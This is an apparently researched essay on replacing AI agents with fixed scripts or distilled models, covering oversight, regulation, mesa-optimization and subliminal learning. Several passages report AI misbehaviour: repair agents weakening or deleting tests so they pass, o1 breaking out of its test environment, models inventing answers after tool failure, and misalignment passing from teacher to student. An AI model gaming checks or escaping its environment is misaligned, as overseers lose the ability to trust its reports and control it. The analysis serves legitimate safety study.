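Even crude guards are valuable. When a guard stops the artist program, the owner pays for one agent run, about 0.22 cents. If a wrong action costs $1, that is as much as about 445 such stops. A guard can therefore raise more than 400 false alarms for every real error it catches and still save money, provided the agent handles the case correctly.

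### How often interfaces break scripts

Kluge and Stocco measured how quickly websites change by taking snapshots of the home pages of 30 popular sites every four months from 2018 to 2023. They spent three months matching buttons and links by hand from one snapshot to the next, which gave 10,376 pairs. For each pair, they checked whether three standard locators still worked. A locator is the rule a script uses to find an element, such as its internal name or its path through the page's structure.

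In 55% of the pairs, all the locators still worked after four months. In 26%, only the full path had broken, so a script that used the element's internal name would still have worked. In the remaining 19%, all the locators had broken. This share varied widely by site, from 6 of 727 pairs at Fidelity to 103 of 240 at Netflix. These figures leave out elements that disappeared altogether, so they understate how often locators break. But popular home pages probably change more than the screens inside an accounting program.

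A script usually needs to find several elements on a page. If each has a 19% chance of becoming unfindable within four months and the breaks are independent, a script that uses five of them has about a two-thirds chance of breaking in that time. The true figure should be lower, because a redesign tends to break many elements on a page at once.

Even if a fixed policy breaks every four months, a busy task runs many times between breaks. At a thousand invoices a month, the policy breaks once in 4,000 runs. By the earlier break-even figures, a fixed policy for a task as cheap as the artist task would still easily save money at that rate if a model does the rebuilding, but not if each repair needs an hour of human review.

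Developers' records confirm that this kind of upkeep is common, though they don't provide a rate. Santos de Moura and colleagues searched 359 open-source projects for changes to the locators in their automatic tests and found 9,572 changes in 211 projects. Because some changes are only precautions, the researchers put the old locator back in 580 cases to see whether the change had been needed. These cases came from the four projects they could get running, and the test failed in 449 of them.

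Scripts that read public web pages may last longer. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) describes programs that fetch current answers from live sites and reports that about 5% of them needed repair during its evaluation.

### Specialists on unfamiliar cases

A trained model has no locators to break, but it can depend just as heavily on how things looked in training. On the task it was trained for, a specialist model is often better than a much larger one. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) reports that a 110-million-parameter model trained to classify reports of political conflict was right 79.7% of the time, compared with 65.9% for the best commercial general model without such training.

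*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested what happens when a website's design changes but its tasks and data stay the same. It used an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six designs from different eras of the web. Without any training, a small general model, Qwen-3 4B, solved 18.8% of the tasks on the fifth design. After training on only the oldest design, it solved 23.0% there, but its score fell with almost every newer design and was 9.7% on the fifth, about half what it had been before training.

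Training on five designs instead of one removed the problem. The same model solved 29.7% of the tasks on the sixth design, which it had never seen, compared with 23.0% without training. Even narrow training can be better than none. Llama-3.1 8B could do almost none of the tasks at first, but after training on only the oldest design, it solved 7.1% on the fifth.

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying failure in a 7B model that was trained on examples of successful tool use and then tested with changed tools. In one test, a tool replied that it was obsolete and named its replacement. Accuracy fell by 8.5 points for the model without this training and by 45.3 points for the trained model. The trained model started from a higher score, so it did not necessarily end up less accurate. In another test, a tool that the task required failed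 permanently, and the right response was to give up. The model without this training did so in 12.2% of cases and the trained model in 0.2%. The trained model instead treated the error message as an ordinary result and gave an answer.

This seems to be because its examples contained no failures. When Lv and colleagues added disturbed examples, at a ratio of 0.3, the trained model correctly gave up in 99.6% of the hopeless cases and lost only 5.3 points when a tool had a replacement. Models trained with reinforcement learning followed notices about replacement tools well and recognized when a tool had failed, but they still made up an answer, presumably because their training had rewarded only answers.

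Other specialists have held up well. Iqbal and colleagues compared a trained classifier with Jev, a general model that picks from whatever options it gets, while varying the mix of cases. The two models' confidence became less accurate by similar amounts, with a difference of at most one percentage point on each of five datasets, averaged over 2,000 simulated shifts. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), fine-tuning raised a 0.6B model's accuracy on shifted cases from 57.5% to 64.2% and left a 4B model's unchanged. Size mattered more than training in one of those tests, in which the options included a near-duplicate and the small model lost 14 points while the larger one lost 1.4.

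Almost all of these experiments compare a trained model with an untrained one. Someone who has distilled an agent would rather know how the student compares with its teacher on unfamiliar cases, but good measurements of that are hard to find. Kang and colleagues come close to measuring this. On kinds of questions outside the training set, their tool-using students often matched or beat students of the next size up that had learned only to reason, without tools. A student that has learned to look things up has less to unlearn when the questions change. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies models that grade text, found that a large general model with no extra training was a better choice than a model fine-tuned on material from another field.

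A general agent is not always a safe fallback. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested agents with libraries of stored skills on 355 tasks across three kinds of business website. The agents solved 41% under normal conditions, 35% when the researchers altered the page structure and 19% when pop-up windows blocked the way. General agents must have had trouble with the pop-ups too, not just stored skills, because two of the four systems called a stored skill less than once in five tasks and most of the steps were the agents' own. *AgentHeal* (2026) tested web agents on pages they couldn't open. The agents accepted look-alike sources, kept retrying without success and failed to ask a person for help.

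### Repairing the policy

When a fixed policy breaks, an agent can do the task itself, and a compiler can turn the trace into a new program. Systems differ in how much a repair can change. In Chundru's design for web scripts, the script halts when it can't find an element, and a model supplies a new locator but can't change the order of the steps. *PreAct* lets the agent find an entirely new route and store it.

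Surface changes are fairly easy to repair. The repair agent in *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* fixed every broken program it received. Some repairs don't need a language model. Kluge and Stocco wrote an ordinary algorithm that compares an element's old text, position and other properties with everything on the new page and picks the closest match. It found the right element in 98.8% of the cases where all the standard locators had failed. However, this type of algorithm always returns a match, so if the button is gone, it will pick a different one, and a script that had stopped safely will now continue. Kluge and Stocco's software can warn the owner when the best match is poor.

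Repair also depends on detecting the failure. The question-answering programs went to the repair agent if they crashed, returned nothing or gave an obviously invalid answer. A program that reads last year's figure from a rearranged table would not trigger a repair, because it runs normally and its answer looks valid.

An agent that repairs a script needs a standard for success that it can't change. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes agents that maintained the automatic tests of a web application. When a test failed, an agent sometimes made everything pass by weakening the condition the test checked or by deleting the test. The agents had no independent definition of correct behavior, so they worked towards the only signal they had, which was whether the tests passed. Similarly, if an invoice script stopped on mismatched amounts, an agent repairing it might raise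 the permitted difference.

Retraining a model is riskier than editing a script because it can make the model worse at things it did well before. When Ishmam and Marino trained models on the newest web design and then on the oldest, the models got worse at the newest. A programmer who adds a branch for a new invoice layout can leave the old branch alone and rerun the old cases to check that they still work.

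It is debatable whether an office that keeps an agent only for repairs has become narrow. A fixed script handles almost all of its runs, but the office can still call a general model. That model's influence may even have grown, because an agent that rewrites the script every four months decides how the office will handle the next 4,000 payments, while an agent that processes invoices decides one payment at a time. Chundru's repairs to single locators give the model much less discretion than rewriting a whole script.

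### When the people who knew the task have gone

If the company cancels the agent, broken scripts and odd cases go to a person. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, explained why this often works badly. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is the hardest part. The operator has to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual, but skill fades without the practice that automation has taken away. The first operators of an automated plant can draw on what they learned when they ran it by hand, but their successors don't have that experience.

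Operators can't be relied on to keep watch, either. Bainbridge pointed to evidence that people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, leaving the operator to deal with the fault at its worst. Bainbridge suggested, among other things, letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. Simulators also help, but they can't prepare operators for specific faults that nobody has anticipated.

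Her essay is about control rooms, where operators have minutes to act, whereas a clerk with ten odd invoices has all day. But a clerk who handles only exceptions will slowly forget what a normal invoice looks like, and a new clerk will never have learned.

Regular practice on ordinary cases would help here as well, and it would also catch silent errors. The company could send every hundredth invoice to a clerk or an agent as well as to the script, and compare the results before paying. With an agent as cheap as the one in the artist task, this would cost about two cents a month. If a change makes every entry wrong, the company will find out within 100 invoices. If only 5% of entries are wrong, finding the first error will take about 2,000 invoices on average, or two months. The comparison can also catch a change of goal, as long as somebody has told the clerk or the agent about the new rule.

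A model doesn't lose skill through disuse as a human operator does, because its weights stay the same. Its supplier may retire it, but a newer general model could probably learn the accounting program by using it. The reasons behind the script are harder to recover. For example, the script might tolerate a 2% difference because one supplier rounds its freight charges, and the clerk who knew this might have left years ago. An agent rewriting the script can see the 2% tolerance but can't tell whether it is still needed.

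## Inspecting, testing and regulating fixed policies

An auditor can read the invoice script to see that it tolerates a 2% difference, and can rerun it to see how it treats any past invoice. Nobody can examine a neural network or a general agent so directly, which is a large part of the case for fixed policies. But the advantage varies a lot between kinds of fixed policy, and it helps little if nobody inspects them.

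### What an overseer can do

| | Script | Small neural model | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read it | Yes, if it is short | No, only its training examples | No, only its instructions and traces |
| Replay a decision | Yes, with the data it used | Nearly always, with the same weights and settings | Often not |
| Test every input | Sometimes | Only if it takes very few inputs | No |
| Bound its actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
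| Prove a property | Often | For small networks with numerical inputs | No practical method |

García-Carrasco and colleagues point out that people can inspect a compiled workflow before it runs, though this doesn't make the workflow correct. Being able to replay a decision matters most when someone disputes it. Salesforce argues that "the agent decided" won't satisfy a compliance review. An agent's trace records what it did, but a second run may take a different route, and the supplier may have retired the model by then.

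Exhaustive testing is possible only for small input spaces. A script that depends on eight yes-or-no conditions has $2^8=256$ cases, and a computer can test all of them in a moment. A request of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $10^{100}$ possible sequences, so nobody can test a language model on all its inputs, however small the model is.

Bounds work equally well for all three kinds of policy because they are enforced outside the policy. A bank that refuses transfers above $5,000 will refuse them whether a script or an agent makes the request. But this limit can't stop a wrong payment of $4,000.

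Giving a small model a narrow job doesn't make its inner workings easier to inspect. The 3B model that learned a travel-booking procedure has as many parameters as it had before that training, and none of them is labeled with what it does. A narrow job does make the model easier to test, because the owner knows what a right answer looks like and can collect typical cases.

### Turning a network into a checkable tree

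One way around the problem is to distill the network into something simpler than another network. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) used a decision tree, which is a nested series of questions, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, with an action at the end of each path.

Their method, VIPER, builds on DAgger, with the network as the teacher and the tree as the student. DAgger treats all disagreements alike, but VIPER gives each situation $s$ the weight

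$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the reward expected if the network keeps playing and $Q(s,a)$ is the reward expected if it first takes action $a$. Suppose the network's move is worth 10 points. If the worst move is worth 9.9, the weight is 0.1. If the worst move is worth 2, the weight is 8, and the situation turns up 80 times as often in the training sample. The tree therefore uses its questions where mistakes are expensive. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score and DAgger needed 7,967.

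Bastani and colleagues then proved that a tree never loses a simplified Pong, in which one paddle keeps a ball bouncing off the walls. Each path through the tree assigns one action to a region of situations with flat boundaries, like the regions in a precomputed controller. Within each region, the ball and paddle move by a linear formula, so a solver can search for a starting position in the upper half of the screen from which the ball does not get back there within 40 steps. At its lowest speed, the ball needs 40 steps to cross the screen and return. If no such position exists, the ball always returns to the upper half, where the same argument applies again, so the paddle never misses.

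The 31-node tree had played perfectly in 50 test games, but the solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree, ran the solver again and got their proof. Each check took about five seconds.

The original network did not have this flaw, so the extraction had introduced it. But nobody could check whether the network had other flaws. In another comparison, the researchers measured how far a game situation could change before the policy chose a different move. This took under three seconds per situation for the tree. For a neural network, it took 12 to 649 seconds in four situations and had not finished after an hour in the fifth.

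Verification tools have improved since 2018, but exact verification of neural networks is still NP-hard, and in the worst case the time required grows exponentially with the network's size. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe inputs of one collision-avoidance policy. A probabilistic method found about 90% of them in 0.3 seconds, but with a small error and no guarantee. Verifying transformers, the networks behind language models, remains an open problem because their internal operations break the assumptions of most verifiers and their inputs vary in length. A company that distills its agent into a small language model therefore gets a cheaper model that it still can't verify.

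### What the proofs leave out

VIPER's proof for a different task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, covered only the first ten steps. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) trained three new VIPER trees for this task, all with nearly perfect scores, and checked them over 200 steps. All three passed for ten steps, but none was provably safe for 200, and the researchers found actual runs in which two of them failed.

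One of these trees failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting positions. A test of 1,000 runs has about a 1 in 8,300 chance of catching such a failure, but a controller that starts 100,000 times a day would fail about once every 83 days.

König and colleagues also used the verifier's counterexamples to repair the tree. They traced each failure back to an earlier state from which the tree might still recover, then trained it further from there. On a task in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs with this method produced a tree with a complete 200-step proof, compared with 46 of 60 when the extra training started from ordinary positions. On the pole task, the average proof grew from 64 steps to at least 93, but no tree reached 200, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. The average score on that task fell from 496 to 423.

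These proofs need an exact model of how the world responds. Physics provides one for a pole on a cart, but the owner of an invoice script rarely has one for the accounting program. The owner can often still prove a property of the script itself, for example that it cannot reach the payment step without comparing the amounts.

A computer may be able to verify a decision tree of several thousand nodes that no person understands. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that anyone can trace which rules in a VIPER tree led to an action, but that people can't work through a deep tree in their heads.

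### The same mistake every time

An agent that processes a thousand invoices a month with a random 1% error rate will make about ten mistakes, scattered across suppliers. A script with the same error rate may make all ten on one supplier's invoices every month, and replaying those invoices will produce the same wrong results.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much damage a simple, repeatable rule can do. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared what welfare recipients had reported earning with their annual tax records, using software that spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year of work and then claimed benefits for the other half appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while on benefits. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about A$721 million.

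Repeatability helps once someone has found an error in a fixed policy, because the owner can correct one line and rerun old cases to see who was affected. An agent's scattered mistakes can't be fixed in one place, and finding them may mean checking every case.

### Who reads what the agents write

All this assumes that somebody reads the scripts. The hypothetical company with 10,000 types of task had 2,043 scripts that were worth building if nobody reviewed them. At an hour each, reviewing them all would take one person about a year, and some scripts would change during that year.

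Most evidence on how people review AI-written code comes from public software projects. A developer or an agent proposes a change, called a pull request, and others can comment before someone merges it into the program. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents and found no recorded review for 61%. Other AI tools did most of the reviewing, and a person helped review only about 16% of all the pull requests.

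That low figure partly reflects the projects, since in those with pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI tool, compared with under 2% of their comments on other people's.

Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code over seven months. Their approval rate for this code rose from 27.9% in their earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient toward all code. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. The study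 had no direct measure of code quality to rule this out.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found a more encouraging trend. More than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 the share had fallen close to the rate for human code, about 14%. However, for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. Reviews of agents' code can look more or less independent than reviews of human code, depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer.

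Yu's and Agarwal's findings are compatible, since more changes can get a review while each review becomes lighter. Neither study measures whether reviewers catch mistakes. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. In its experiment, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes faulty code that passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but they often missed the faults that passed the checks and still felt confident, in some cases after misreading evidence of the fault. An invoice script that enters the wrong amount and reports success has this kind of fault.

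GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* warns developers that agents' code is easy to approve because it looks clean. It cites a January 2026 study that found more redundancy and technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder) in agents' changes than in human ones.

Approving a change also doesn't determine who will maintain the code afterwards. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents did not reject AI-written changes as such, but they wanted a limited scope, a stated reason, evidence of testing and a person who would own the code after the merge. When these are missing, the reviewer has to do the work the author skipped. The paper cites a study of 1,000 popular projects in which 118 had a policy on AI contributions, and 74% of those policies required human involvement.

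*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that developers modify agents' code less often than human code, but a larger share of the modifications are corrections. Less modification might mean the code is good, or that nobody feels responsible for it. Office scripts are probably at greater risk of neglect than code maintained by developers, because the clerk who asked for a script may not be able to read it. Since nobody will read 2,043 scripts closely, it makes sense to give each one an owner and save human review for those that can make payments, delete records or make decisions about people.

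### Is an AI-written script an AI system?

Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs, which can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment.

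The European Commission first published guidelines on this definition in February 2025. The July 29 version, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), states that a system need not keep learning while in use. A distilled model with frozen weights is therefore still an AI system. The guidelines exclude basic data processing, such as a database query or an ordinary spreadsheet, and some long-established statistical methods. They also exclude a chess program that searches for moves using hand-written rules, although this is the standard example of a direct optimizer.

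Suppose a language model writes the invoice script, and the finished script makes no model calls. One can fairly argue from the text that the script is an AI system. The Act's introductory recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons", and a model defined these rules. The guidelines count the building phase as part of a system's life, and they describe basic data processing as involving no learning, reasoning or modelling "at any stage of the system lifecycle". Compiling traces into a program looks like reasoning during the building phase.

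The argument against counting the script as an AI system is that the model did the inferring and the script doesn't. Under the guidelines, a system should be judged by its own architecture and functionality, and this script only compares numbers and fills in fields. If AI authorship were enough, a large share of new business software would count as AI systems because a coding agent helped write it. That is hard to reconcile with recital 12, which is meant to separate AI from simpler traditional software. An ordinary AI-written script therefore probably falls outside the definition, but the wording isn't conclusive.

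A VIPER tree is more likely to fall within the scope of AI regulation, because machine learning produced its rules from data. The same tree written by hand would probably fall outside that scope, even though the two programs would behave identically.

Lawyers have complained that the Commission's guidelines don't draw clear lines. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) finds no obvious logic in the guidelines' examples and argues that the guidelines magnify a contradiction in recital 12 about human-defined rules. For instance, early medical expert systems count as AI even though human experts supplied their knowledge. Privacy World's *The Reality of What an AI System Is* (2025) reads the guidelines as excluding "manually programmed scripts", which leaves the status of scripts not written by hand unclear. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's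 Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

The answer hardly matters for invoices, since the Act imposes no duties on most AI systems. It could matter a great deal for a script that decides who qualifies for welfare benefits, a use that the Act lists as high-risk. Duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight can apply only if the script is an AI system. Even then, the Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people.

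### Rules that follow the use

US medical-device law avoids this problem because it depends mainly on what software is for. A program that calculates insulin doses can be a medical device whether it is a neural network or a few lines of arithmetic, regardless of who or what wrote it.

A medical device manufacturer normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, which discourages retraining. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission.

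The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it finalized in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. A company whose software flags possible strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner, provided it still finds a stated share of strokes in a separate set of test scans. The plan could not extend the software to tumors, because that would be a new use.

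The manufacturer commits to the test before it knows how the retrained model will perform. The agents that repaired software tests by weakening them had no standard fixed in advance. A plan like this could also suit an office that lets an agent repair its scripts.

Functional-safety standards, which engineers use for equipment such as press interlocks, are stricter about change. The general standard, IEC 61508, grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, the strictest. At levels 2 to 4, its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults and against software that reconfigures itself while running. Engineers must also analyze the impact of any modification and repeat the affected checks. They can at least begin to assess a frozen model this way, by treating it as one version of a program, but they would have to keep reassessing a model that learned continuously.

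A frozen model still has to meet the rest of the standard, which is difficult when nobody can explain its decisions line by line. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, distinguishes AI that runs inside a safety system from AI that engineers use only to develop one. A language model that writes an interlock program is a development tool, but its output still has to be checked. IEC 61508 puts development tools that contribute to the running code in its most demanding tool class.

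### Easier to hold to account, easier to exempt

For someone who has lost a benefit, a fixed rule has advantages over an agent. An official can show the rule, name the person who approved it and rerun the calculation, and a court can strike the rule down for everyone. An agent might have treated two similar claimants differently for reasons that don't appear in its trace.

But the same step can mean that AI law no longer covers the decision. A benefits office could have a general agent work out eligibility rules from past cases, save them as a script and stop using the agent. If the script falls outside the EU definition of an AI system, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems no longer apply, even though the model shaped every rule and claimants face the same decisions. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models apply to the model's supplier, not the office.

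Fixed policies are still subject to laws that don't specifically target AI. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rest solely on automated processing of personal data, whatever technique is used. Robodebt's averaging was unlawful under ordinary welfare law, but the government used it for about four years before conceding this in court.

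## Which AI risks narrowing removes and which it leaves

A script that pays invoices without making model calls can pay the wrong supplier, but it can't plan to do so, look for extra access, hide an error from an auditor or obey an instruction planted in an invoice. A general agent with the same job could do all of these. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. A company that replaces an agent with such a script removes these risks from every run the script takes over. The benefit would be far greater if all advanced AI could consist of bounded systems, and according to one well-known proposal, most of it could.

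### Advanced AI as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) described comprehensive AI services, in which many separate systems each do a bounded task, as an alternative to the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. His main example is translation. A translator might benefit from superhuman knowledge of history and chemistry, but its task ends once it has turned one text into another. So a service can have very broad knowledge and still be bounded in what it does.

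Drexler assumes that people value AI for particular services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no service needs every ability. People will keep wanting new services, but developing a service is also a task that AI can learn to do. The system that develops a translator doesn't have to be part of the translator. The translator doesn't change after release, so its developers can test it thoroughly beforehand and have competing systems check it. They can also limit what it knows, for example by distilling it into a smaller model. Drexler concludes that there is little practical reason to build a self-modifying general agent, which would be harder to make and control and would provide nothing extra.

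The invoice script fits this description well, since a general agent develops the service and the script provides it. Drexler's premises hold on stable tasks. Compiled programs did the AppWorld tasks as reliably as the agent at about a hundredth of the cost, and their owner could test them before using them.

The premises are weaker for tasks that keep changing. Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) points out that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. To write his reply, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how separate services would share that work. People also use the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If many services need the same abilities, one system that has them all and learns new tasks quickly should be more efficient than separate services.

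Ngo also worried about the system that combines the services. It would need to understand the world broadly and carry out long plans, and if it had goals, it could use the services to pursue them. He expects companies to remove people from such systems for efficiency. For example, a company would have no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous.

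Language models have since supported Ngo's point about shared abilities. One model can translate, write code and answer medical questions, and Anthropic stopped building separate agents for separate fields. But most of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues studied use a general model to do one bounded job in a fixed order of steps, much as Drexler would have wanted.

Drexler thought people could still use services to do harm or to build dangerous agents, and that interacting services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He saw no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and thought somebody would probably build unsafe agents unless others actively prevented it.

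### Why agents have an advantage

The independent writer Gwern Branwen had already argued in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition would favor agents over "tool AIs". A tool AI only gives information, such as the routes a map app suggests, and leaves the action to a person.

Branwen's economic argument for removing people from decisions is that they are slow. If a person accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed. In general, if people take up a share $h$ of the time, speeding up everything else can't make the process more than $1/h$ times as fast. The better the AI gets, the more a company gains by removing the person. Customers also want results more than advice.

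The argument from speed supports systems that act without approval, and these can be fixed policies, such as an automatic trading program or the invoice script. On a stable task, the pressure for speed favors scripts at least as much as agents, because scripts are faster. That pressure threatens human review, which also accounted for nearly all the cost of replacing an agent in the earlier examples.

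Branwen's other argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from and what to try next. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself. Branwen adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose to do nothing except answer. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and it leaves out the cost of running the agent. An agent's ability to find a better method can be worth a great deal on a changing task, but on a solved, stable one it may be worth less to the owner than the money saved by using a script. Branwen warns that a system trained only on routine cases may avoid the risks of being an agent but still be dangerous, because it fails badly on anything unusual.

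Language models have partly weakened this second argument, since they learned a great deal from fixed collections of text without acting. But Branwen notes that GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, was already good at imitating agents. Developers then trained later models to act because, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, users want agents and building them makes business sense.

Branwen also quotes a more direct objection to narrowing, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that writing special-purpose software for every task in a modern economy would take so long that some tasks would change and new ones would appear before it was ready. Compilers that need only minutes per task have weakened this objection considerably. But those compilers are general models, so somebody still has to keep one running as long as new tasks appear.

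### Does narrow training produce stored rules?

A reader can see whether a short script searches for plans, but it is much harder to tell whether a neural network does. This matters because a network that searches for ways to reach an internal goal can behave in new situations in ways that nobody saw in testing. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, because it is an optimizer produced by another optimizer, the training process.

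The network's goal may differ from the one its developers trained it for. In one example, an agent learns to reach the door of a maze, and all the doors in training are red. The agent may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and its training score would be the same either way. If the doors are then blue and other objects are red, an agent that learned to reach red things will navigate skillfully to the wrong object.

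Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied tasks favor search and restricted tasks favor stored rules. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. Suppose training can supply $P$ bits in total, for $N$ situations that each need a completely different policy. It can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a search procedure that contributes $x$ bits in whatever situation arises, and it divides the rest among stored rules for the $N$ situations. Each situation then receives

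$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the $x$ that makes this as large as possible. The paper leaves $f$ open. If $P=100$ and $f(x)=x^2$, for example, the best $x$ is $N/2$, up to a maximum of 10, where building the search procedure uses up all 100 bits.

| Number of situations | Bits per situation from stored rules | Bits from search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.75 | 0.5 |
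| 2 | 49.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 20 or more | 0 | 10 |

The paper calls this a toy model, and real situations usually overlap, so a rule for one invoice also helps with the next. Still, the model gives a reason to train many restricted systems instead of one general system, and the paper suggests separate AI services as a way to do this.

A network trained on a restricted task may still learn to search instead of storing rules. If it trains on one long maze, a list of all the turns may take up more space than a general method for solving mazes. Training that favors compact solutions could then produce a search procedure that works on every maze. Training that penalizes long running times has the opposite effect, because looking up a rule is faster than searching. A distilled specialist is usually both small and fast, so the theory doesn't give a clear prediction for it. Tasks that require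 predicting people also make search more likely, according to Hubinger and colleagues, so there is more reason to worry about a model that deals with customers than about one that extracts merchants' names from bank transactions.

The more serious problem is that the argument concerns all of a network's training. Most of the specialists described earlier started as general language models, which learned from an enormous variety of text before being trained on invoices or bookings. The later narrow training doesn't undo that. The argument better fits a decision tree, or a small network trained from scratch on one task.

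In 2019 there was little evidence on whether networks learn to search, partly because researchers had few ways to examine them. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, with its built-in search switched off. From the network's internal activity in selected positions, they could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, which suggests that it had learned to look ahead. Chess is only one job, but nearly every game reaches new positions, so $N$ in the toy model is large. It is therefore hard to judge whether a specialist searches from the name of its job.

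Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) observed something like the red-door problem in an agent trained on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as skillfully as before. The agent might only have learned to keep going right, so this isn't evidence of search. But it shows that a narrowly trained policy can competently do the wrong thing, whether or not it has an internal goal.

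### What a student takes over from its teacher

Distilling an agent may not remove its bad traits, even if the student sees only the teacher's work on one task. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pick up its teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After filtering out everything except numbers, they trained a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

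Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed that narrow training can have broad effects. After they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. In a second experiment, Cloud and colleagues used a teacher with this problem and again trained a student on its number lists, after removing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of open questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

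The trait generally passed from teacher to student only when both had the same base model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not affect Qwen, a model from another company. Cloud and colleagues explained this by proving that if two networks start from the same weights, one small training step towards the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, whatever the outputs are about. Training on numbers can therefore change the weights that affect the student's answers about owls.

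Later work has narrowed the finding. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) reproduced it in a small model from Google but found it fragile, since paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a common way of training adapters, the small sets of extra weights described earlier. If that is right, an owner could avoid the effect by training all of a model's weights, but would lose the savings from hosting many specialists as adapters on one server. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so the paper could examine the effect only in models with public weights.

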